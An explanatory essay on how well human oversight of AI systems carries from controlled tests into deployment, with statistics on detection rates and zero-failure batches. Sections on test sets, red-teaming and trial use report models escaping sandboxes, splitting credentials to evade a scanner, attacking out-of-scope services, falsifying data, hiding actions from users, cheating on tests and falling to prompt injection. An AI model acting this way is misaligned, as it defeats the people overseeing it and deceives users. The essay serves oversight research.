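# Whether human oversight of AI systems remains effective beyond controlled testing

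## What counts as effective human oversight?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and can intervene to prevent or limit harm. For example, a radiologist might check a program's reading of a head scan before acting on it. A programmer might watch an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, programs and websites, and halt it when it starts deleting the wrong folder. Lawmakers want human oversight where an AI system's mistakes can do serious damage, such as in medicine, education and the courts, because technical safeguards do not remove every risk.

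Before an AI system is released, people usually examine it in a controlled test, where the testers choose the inputs, setting, duration and reviewers. In deployment, the system is used for real work and the testers no longer make those choices. A test may show that reviewers caught the system's failures, but not whether they will keep catching them in deployment. Judging that requires a clear idea of what oversight has to achieve. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself lead to better outcomes.

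Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. It is harder for the person to spot bad outputs and override them, which means rejecting or changing what the system proposed. The most demanding form is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone, because the person must also avoid adding errors by overriding correct outputs.

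### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticize regulators and researchers for using "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a phrase they take from the literature on company boards. Oversight is watching what someone or something else does, then correcting it or learning from it. For example, software can enforce a spending limit without anyone watching, which is control. Reviewing the software's spending each month is oversight and doesn't stop any payments.

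The two overlap in what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight, where a person watches a running system and uses a control when something goes wrong. "Human oversight" in law and in most of the research means roughly this combination of monitoring and power to intervene. The distinction still matters because either part can fail without the other. For example, a person may see a failure but have no way to stop it. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement, which seems right because a control that a person must trigger does nothing if that person never notices a reason to use it.

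### Before, during and after the action

People can review an action before it happens, as when a manager approves a large payment before the bank sends it. With an AI agent, the user does this through a permission prompt, approving or refusing one proposed action. Such review can prevent harm, but it requires a person to decide on every action.

A person can monitor a system while it acts, as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. The instructor has to see a cyclist, understand the danger and brake before the car reaches the cyclist. This is impossible with some systems, and Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. They also argue that live oversight of AI-written changes to complex software means little, because even the developers often do not understand what a change will do.

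An audit happens after the fact, so it can repair damage only where the damage is reversible. A bank can sometimes recover a fraudulent transfer, but in other cases an audit can only help prevent a repetition. Some failures, though, are visible only across many cases. A radiologist correcting one report cannot tell that a program's accuracy has been slipping for months, or that it performs worse for one group of patients than another. Gaube and colleagues therefore want separate people to monitor the aggregate figures, with the power to retrain the system or change how the hospital uses it.

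An audit also requires reading the system's logs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked a team of five AI agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and a user who wanted to check how they reached their answer would have had to read a log of 7,230 words.

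### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions from what a person would need to reduce risk. They consider an overseer effective only if all four hold.

- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help.
- **Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference. A broken stop button does not provide it, and neither does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default.
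- **Self-control** is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Someone supervising a fleet of driverless cars may find the work so dull that their mind wanders, and then they have lost it.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to do the job properly. A hiring manager whose task is to bring in the best candidates, and who must also guard against unfair rankings, may have reasons to let an unfair ranking stand.

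According to Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility also requires all of the first three conditions. An organisation that denies its overseers knowledge or power therefore cannot fairly blame them for the harm they failed to prevent.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in the subject 82 test answers graded by an AI system, a sample solution, and 20 minutes to check the grades, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Although they had the expertise, epistemic access also takes time.

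Passi and Singh, who draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divide oversight into a different set of components: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works (for example, by limiting which files it can access), and intervening promptly when it fails. They say intervention depends on the other three.

Both accounts judge oversight ineffective when a reviewer has a working stop button and full authority to press it but cannot tell when to press it. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she has causal power but lacks epistemic access. For Passi and Singh, she lacks the knowledge or the observation that intervention depends on. They do not consider her situation unusual. In the agent systems they have studied, builders put most of their effort into intervention, some into control, and less into knowledge and observation, partly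 because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

The accounts differ over how to help the overseer. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. They knew how to do the analysis but had not yet looked at the agent's steps. Under Sterz and colleagues' scheme, ignorance of the method and ignorance of the steps are both failures of epistemic access. Separating knowledge from observation is more useful to whoever has to fix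 the problem, because it shows whether the overseer needs training or better records.

A reviewer may know when to press the button but be at the end of a double shift, or have a bonus that depends on how many cases she clears. Passi and Singh urge employers to give overseers time and resources, but none of their four components directly covers these problems. The other list does, under self-control and fitting intentions. The lists are therefore best used together to find out why oversight is failing, though neither provides a measure of how often it fails.

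### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, turns part of this into legal duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, under intended use and under misuse that one could reasonably foresee. Some safeguards the provider builds in; others it specifies for the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

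- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

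For systems that identify people remotely by their bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum when the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarizes who the overseers are. Under the related Article 26, the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them, though private users at home have no such duty. The overseers may be employees who use the system in their own work.

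Most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions have a counterpart in Article 14. The powers to override and to stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the law governs conduct rather than motives. Article 14 obliges the provider to make it possible for the reviewer to understand when to press the button, but it cannot ensure that she will understand this when she needs to. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also stresses this limit. The Article also does not specify what share of failures an overseer should catch, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a clear standard for "effective" as a remaining challenge. Evidence is therefore needed to establish whether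 the legal duties produce oversight that works.

### Counting failures, catches and false alarms

The failure rate is the share of a system's outputs or actions that are seriously wrong or harmful. The detection rate is the share of failures shown to a reviewer that the reviewer catches. A false alarm occurs when the reviewer rejects a sound output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight as signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people distinguish signals from noise. Catches and false alarms are analysed together because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but provides no useful oversight.

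Organisations can easily count approvals, but they may read too much into the number. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 (2%) are failures, and three reviewers each go through all 1,000.

| Reviewer | Failures caught, of 20 | Sound outputs rejected, of 980 | Approval rate | Failures let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 | 2 | 98% | 2 |
| Guessing | 0 | 20 | 98% | 20 |
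| Approving everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |

The careful reviewer and the guessing reviewer have identical approval rates, and one of them is worthless. The arithmetic is general. If *f* is the failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *a* the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then

approval rate = 1 − *f* × *d* − (1 − *f*) × *a*.

When *f* is 2%, a reviewer who catches every failure has an approval rate only two percentage points lower than one who catches none, and a few extra false alarms can hide that difference. A high approval rate doesn't prove negligence either, since a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of outputs if only one in 1,000 is a failure. Telling good reviewers from bad ones requires knowing which outputs were failures, independently of the reviewers' own verdicts.

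Reviewers rarely see every output, and catching a failure doesn't fix it. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of oversight that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers look at half of the outputs, catch 90% of the failures among them and fix 80% of those they catch, oversight fixes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%, of all failures. A test that showed reviewers every output and measured only detection would give a figure of 90%.

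### Two ways a test result can fail to carry over

Suppose a controlled test finds that an AI system fails on 2% of outputs and reviewers catch 90% of the failures, so 2 failures per 1,000 outputs get past them. In deployment, 10 per 1,000 get past. The system's failure rate could have risen to 10% while reviewers still catch 90% of failures. Or the failure rate could still be 2%, with reviewers now catching only half of the failures. The same number of failures gets through in both cases, but the first calls for fixing the model, perhaps by retraining it, while the second calls for helping the reviewers, who might need a smaller caseload if they are tired.

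Ignoring false alarms, the approval rate was 98.2% in the test. It falls to 91% if the system has got worse, but rises to 99% if the reviewers have got worse. A manager who watched only the approval rate would mistake worse reviewing for a better system.

Both kinds of change happen for ordinary reasons. Gaube and colleagues point to model drift, in which a system's performance degrades over time. On the human side, Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone on board can take the wheel when rain blocks the sensors. If the operator then starts using the car to transport children, that oversight is lost, even if the driving software is unchanged. The two changes can also happen together, because a system that begins to fail in new ways may produce failures its reviewers have never learned to recognise. If the failure rate is 10% and reviewers detect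 50% of failures, they miss 50 failures in every 1,000 outputs, 25 times as many as in the test.

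## What can people learn from supervising a limited batch of tests?

A batch is the limited set of outputs or actions that people examine in one controlled test. Because testers choose its size and contents, they can study a suspicious case far more closely than most people could once the system is in general use. They can learn that a failure exists, or that one version of a system is worse than another, but usually not how often failures will occur in use, because they tend to fill the batch with cases chosen to provoke failures.

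Developers test a model with fixed test sets, red-teaming and trial use, grade the results, and then decide whether to release it. These steps overlap, and developers repeat them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, documents most of them.

### Fixed test sets

Testers write a set of tasks and criteria for judging the responses, then run each new version of the model on the same tasks. In one of OpenAI's sets, the model is doing office work when it meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and it fails if it looks for a way around the barrier. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra failed in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on it.

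Astra is clearly better than Sol on these tasks, but it clearly still has the fault. The 19% does not predict how often the fault will occur in ordinary use, because OpenAI ran the test without safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the workarounds. OpenAI also builds some of its other test sets from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that error rates on those sets do not represent average use. Such sets can still show which model performs better on hard cases.

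A clean test result needs to be interpreted just as carefully. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that two OpenAI models escaped containment and breached the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In response, OpenAI created a test that gave the model very hard hacking exercises and placed vulnerable services nearby that it had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol attacked those services in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

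The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in a different scenario, in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs.

All three results concern the same kind of fault, attacking something outside the scope of an exercise, but the rates are 0%, 12% and 0.4%. Someone who saw only OpenAI's test might have concluded that the fault was gone. The institute's figures are uncertain because Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and nobody yet knows how much that affected its actions.

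### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means searching for inputs or situations that make a system fail. A red-teamer can adjust each attempt based on how the system responded to earlier ones, which a fixed test set doesn't allow. In a spring 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Every agent failed at least once in every category of attack.

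Models now do much of this work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes "auditor" agents that change a task or its surroundings, observe what the model does, and try again. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and writes a fixed test for it.

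One successful attack proves that a failure is possible. The share of attacks that succeed is much less informative, because it depends on how hard the attackers try. For example, Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system reads. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27% for Sol. The comparison is useful, but both figures would be different with one attempt or a hundred, and real attackers choose how many attempts to make.

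Finding little misbehaviour is also weak evidence when the search was short. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nonetheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour follows human intent. Apollo's reasons were the short testing period and how often Astra remarked that it might be in a test.

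### Trial use

In trial use, a small group, usually the developer's own staff, gives the model real work while others monitor it. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests of the model had not captured what it later did. In one run, it was told to post results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and also posted them to a public site. In another, a scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

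OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. Then it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Unlike most of the tests described so far, the replay tested the oversight as well as the model. However, it covered only a small batch of known failures, and even when the safeguards catch a failure, the user still has to judge the alert correctly.

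A developer can also imitate trial use with records of past work. OpenAI collected 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, then asked Astra and Sol to each redo the final step. Another model simulated the responses of files and programs. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Serious misbehaviour includes deleting cloud data without asking and switching off monitoring.

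Of these methods, this one comes closest to measuring how often failures occur in ordinary work. Its result is far below the 19% on the barrier test, partly because the barrier test also counted minor workarounds. But it covers only one company's engineers, and OpenAI treats it as a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users. The count also leaves out anything the monitor did not detect.

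### Grading the results

People cannot read tens of thousands of runs to decide which outputs were failures, so models do much of the grading and people check part of it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute does this. The institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as assistants inside an AI company. It built scenarios that varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the model under test, and whether that model worked alone or with a user. Another model played the user and simulated the tools' responses. A grader model then flagged runs that looked like sabotage.

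People reviewed a subset of the flagged runs, and every one was a false alarm. Without that review, the institute might have reported sabotage that never happened. But reading flagged runs shows only how often the grader raises false alarms, not how much sabotage it misses. Souly and colleagues say the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on. They also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of escaping notice. Their finding of no sabotage is therefore, as they say, initial evidence about a particular set of scenarios.

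### A right answer from a wrong method

Graders can also go wrong by looking only at the final result. The fruit-fly laboratory that Passi and Singh studied is a good example because its scientists were experts looking for failures. They turned pieces of ordinary laboratory work into tasks they could repeat with different agents, including Claude Code and Codex. They ran the agents under set conditions and examined the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work.

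The agent that used one fly to represent the whole group passed because that fly happened to be typical. It had picked a fly with plenty of labelled data and in effect copied that fly's figures to all the others. The scientists discovered this shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, and the verdict in the laboratory was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The method matters even when the answer is right. Suppose five flies move at 4, 9, 10, 11 and 16 millimetres per second, so the group average is 10. An agent that reports the third fly's speed instead of calculating the average gets the right answer, but if it relies on the fifth fly, it reports 16. If a batch contained only lucky picks, the agent would get a perfect score and seem reliable, although it would fail as soon as its chosen fly was unusual.

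The problem also occurs outside biology. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past cases of reward hacking, in which agents scored well on a test without doing the intended task. They found eight recurring flaws in test design that make reward hacking possible, and built a tool that searches tests for such flaws before anyone relies on the scores.

Reviewing the steps helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. In another task at the same laboratory, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, can quickly check the labels on a graph, where the left and right legs should move in opposite phase. But one programming language the agent may use counts from zero and another counts from one. If the agent doesn't adjust for this when it passes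 data between them, every label shifts by one video frame. The program still runs without an error, and the graph still looks plausible. A reviewer without Ryo's knowledge, or in more of a hurry, could easily approve the faulty labels.

### The decision to release

The evidence then goes to people who can hold the model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

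The best argument for supervising batches of tests is that it sometimes stops a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards. The model had improved in other ways, and according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less prone to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

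A batch of tests can show that a model does worse than its predecessor on faults that matter. OpenAI needed to know this, but it did not need to know how many users the model would deceive each month. The Free Press Journal reports that the model scored lower in two safety evaluations but does not name them. Tests had already affected an earlier model in the series. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expanded its safety testing and paused some internal work because it could not rule out that that model had "critical" hacking abilities.

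However, a poor result does not automatically block a release. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although its tests showed that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The tests also showed that it was easier to talk into breaking its rules, and OpenAI changed the conditions under which the model refuses high-risk requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes both findings from OpenAI's safety report. People had to decide which faults were tolerable, because a test score cannot determine that.

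### How sharply a small test can separate models

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of cheating with only 25 scenarios. Each gives an agent a chance to score well without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A company choosing an agent would learn a lot from a gap that large, even if every figure were off by several points.

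The rates themselves transfer less well to other settings. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test of similar behaviour by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That is almost three times Gray Swan's figure for the same model. Grok and Gemini models did badly in both tests, with rates of 78% and 75% on CheatBench. Both tests show these models cheating much more than Opus 5.5, but neither can be used to predict how often any of them will cheat at a particular company.

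Even a low rate can add up to many cases of cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If the 0.8% rate held in actual use, an agent that met 1,000 such opportunities would cheat about eight times. Running the same 25 scenarios more often would give a more exact rate for those scenarios, but it would not show whether the rate holds in other situations.

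### What changes at release

When a system goes into deployment, several conditions that the testers had fixed begin to vary.

| Condition | Controlled test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | The testers set it | It grows with use |
| Mix of inputs | Mostly known problems and hard cases | Whatever users bring, including tasks nobody foresaw |
| Share of failures | Often high by design | Usually much lower, but unknown |
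| Reviewers' time and expertise | Specialists who can reread a log | Often users with their own work to finish |
| Users' behaviour | Scripted, simulated or limited by the test | People learn what works and change what they ask |

More cases and a wider mix of inputs give rare failures more chances to appear. Attackers who adapt make this worse. In the 2025 competition, people could reuse successful attacks with minimal changes, and methods that worked on the most secure systems often worked on models from other companies too. Once someone shares such an attack, others can repeat it without the work of finding it, so the failure rate can rise even though the model hasn't changed.

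The share of failures affects the reviewers. Someone reading 100 of Astra's runs on the barrier test would find about 19 failures, while someone reading the simulated coding tasks would find one flagged as serious in about every 1,600. Recognising failures well when about one case in five is a failure does not show that a person will still notice them when nearly every case is sound.

The reviewers usually change as well. Before release, they are specialists who know they are looking for deception or sabotage. Afterwards, the person best placed to catch a failure may be an accountant trying to finish a spreadsheet. Most of the tests described here measure how often the model fails, but not how often the accountant would notice.

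### When supervising a batch is meaningful

How much a batch can establish depends on the claim people want it to support. One confirmed case is enough to show that a failure can happen, however unusual the input. Showing that a new version is worse requires testing both versions on the same tasks, with the same settings and grading. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across its older safety reports because its graders and test sets change over time. Models may perform differently in real use than in a test, but their ranking can stay the same. OpenAI found that models that did better on a test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use.

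To estimate how often failures will occur, testers need cases from the work the system will actually do, and enough of them for rare failures to show up. Graders need to examine how the system reached its results, and people should read some of the runs that the automatic grader passed as well as those it flagged. Even then, the estimate applies only while the system, its tools and its users stay roughly the same. For example, a company that tested an agent on spreadsheets needs to run a new test if it then gives the agent access to its payment system.

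These tests are of little use unless the people who see the results can delay or stop the release, as OpenAI's staff could with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that wants to claim human oversight will catch the remaining failures also has to test the overseers. That means giving the accountant, or someone like her, a normal day's work at a normal pace with a few known failures hidden in it, and counting how many she finds.

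## How many failures can a clean test batch hide?

Suppose an insurance company runs a controlled test of an AI system that drafts decisions on claims. Reviewers read 300 drafts and find no serious errors. The company then deploys the system, which drafts 100,000 decisions a day. The true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 a day.

Even that limit holds only if the test claims are a random sample of later claims, each draft succeeds or fails independently, and the reviewers catch every failure. Real tests often meet none of these conditions, and the limit then rises or stops applying.

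### The highest failure rate that fits a clean batch

If the system fails on a share *p* of drafts, one draft is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* drafts in a batch are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the luckier the company would have to be to get a clean batch. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate where a clean batch would turn up only 5% of the time:

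(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 drafts this gives 0.99%. A shortcut called the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, gives 1%. It comes from taking the natural logarithm of both sides of the equation. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so −*np* ≈ −3.

If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such batches would be clean. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the company knew before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The 5% cutoff is a convention. A company that chose a 1% cutoff instead would calculate the upper limit on the failure rate as 4.6/*n*, which here is 1.5%.

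Doctors have long used this arithmetic. In the 1990s, surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after *n* such operations the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*.

A larger batch lowers the limit, but only in proportion to its size. Reviewers would have to read 30,000 drafts without finding a failure to lower it to 1 in 10,000, and 300,000 to lower it to 1 in 100,000. The system produces 300,000 drafts in three days, and even if reviewers found no failures in them, the company still could not rule out one failure a day.

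The limit is also higher for any one kind of claim. If 20 of the 300 drafts concerned flood damage, the exact formula gives a limit of 14% for flood claims. The company might reasonably trust the system with claims in general and still know very little about how it handles flood claims.

Finding one serious error in 300 drafts, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. A manager might approve the system after a clean batch and be alarmed by a single error, although the two results are compatible with much the same range of failure rates.

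### How often a flawed system passes

The limit describes a bad case. A fairly good system might fail once in 10,000 drafts. The chance that all 300 test drafts are sound would then be 0.9999^300, or 97%, but the system would still produce about 10 failures a day in use, or 3,650 a year.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 drafts are all sound | Average failures per day in 100,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
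| 1 in 100 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 300 | 37% | 333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

The test is good at exposing a system that fails on several drafts in every hundred, but it barely distinguishes between the systems in the last two rows, although one fails ten times as many customers as the other. Whether 10 failures a day is acceptable depends on how much harm they do. Wrongly refusing to pay for ten people's surgery could ruin their lives, while putting the wrong claim number on ten letters would be a nuisance.

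### A worst case is not a best guess

The test could not rule out 1,000 failures a day, but planning for that many on this basis alone would be a mistake. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that people should combine the test result with everything else they know, instead of reporting only the upper limit.

One example from Winkler and colleagues is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one reacted. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead began by assuming that the new agent's average risk was like the old one's, with a 95% chance that it was below 0.75%. After the 167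 patients, their upper limit was 0.11% and their best estimate was 0.022%.

Using the worst case can also backfire by making a dangerous disease look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's false-positive rate was at the rule-of-three limit, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% under the paper's best estimate of that rate.

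A similar problem occurs in drug safety, where some side effects are found only after a drug is on sale. Regulators advise companies to estimate how common these are from the 3/*n* limit in the original trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

The insurance company may also have results from an earlier version of the system. Suppose people carefully checked 10,000 of that version's drafts and found 10 failures. If the company treats those drafts as equally good evidence about the new version, it now has 10 failures in 10,300 drafts. The clean batch of 300 lowers its best estimate only from 100 failures a day to 97.

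This only works if the new version resembles the old one. A contrast agent's chemistry gives some reason to expect a similar risk, but a retrained model can get worse unexpectedly, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that relies on an older version's record should therefore give it less weight than the same number of drafts from the new version. How much less is a matter of judgement, whereas with the rule of three nobody can skew the result by choosing a convenient starting assumption.

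### Reviewers who miss failures

A failure spoils a clean batch only if a reviewer notices it. If reviewers catch a share *d* of failures, the probability that a given draft is faulty and that they catch the fault is *p* × *d*. The clean batch therefore puts a limit of 3/*n* on *p* × *d*, and the limit on the failure rate itself becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*).

If the reviewers catch 90% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for 300 drafts rises from 1% to 1.1%. If they catch half, the limit is 2%, or 2,000 failures a day. If they catch one in ten, it is about 10%. Reviewers who catch nothing will always report a clean batch, so their report puts no limit on the failure rate.

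The batch cannot show which of these situations the company is in, so the company has to measure the detection rate separately by hiding known errors among the drafts. The rate will probably vary by type of error. Reviewers may catch nearly every wrong payment amount but few misread exclusion clauses, so a clean batch is most likely to hide errors that are hard to spot.

Researchers who study the side effects of treatments face the same difficulty. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients took part, and for how long. Time matters in insurance too, because a wrongful refusal may look fine to a reviewer and come to light only months later, when the customer appeals.

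### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Reviewing one draft per claim shows only whether the system got that claim right on that occasion. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same claim can produce a sound draft on one run and a faulty one on the next. Running each of the 300 claims many times can reveal failures that a single run would miss.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call the probability that a query produces a bad output the query's elicitation probability. For example, a claim that leads to a faulty draft in 2 of every 1,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.2%. Reviewers who saw only one draft would probably consider the claim harmless.

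They then define two kinds of risk for a set of queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one bad output occurs when the system answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If each of 100,000 claims has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is a negligible 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The company would have at least one failure on most days, even though its staff could not identify any single claim as dangerous.

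To forecast the worst-query risk in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues look at how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as a test set grows. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. If *Q* is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then

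log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants and *a* is negative. Since log(1/*n*) equals −log *n*, rearranging gives

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, read off *Q* for the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert it back into a probability. The published rearrangement has the wrong sign in front of *b*.

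For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 claims, one claim in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%. The corresponding scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so a tenfold increase in the number of claims raises *Q* by 0.29. Two more tenfold increases, each raising *Q* by the same amount, give a forecast score of −1.36 for the 100,000 claims in a normal day. That score corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 2%, so the worst claim that day would go wrong about once in 50 attempts, compared with about once in 1,000 for the worst claim in the test.

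Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst query among another 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast with the actual risk. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

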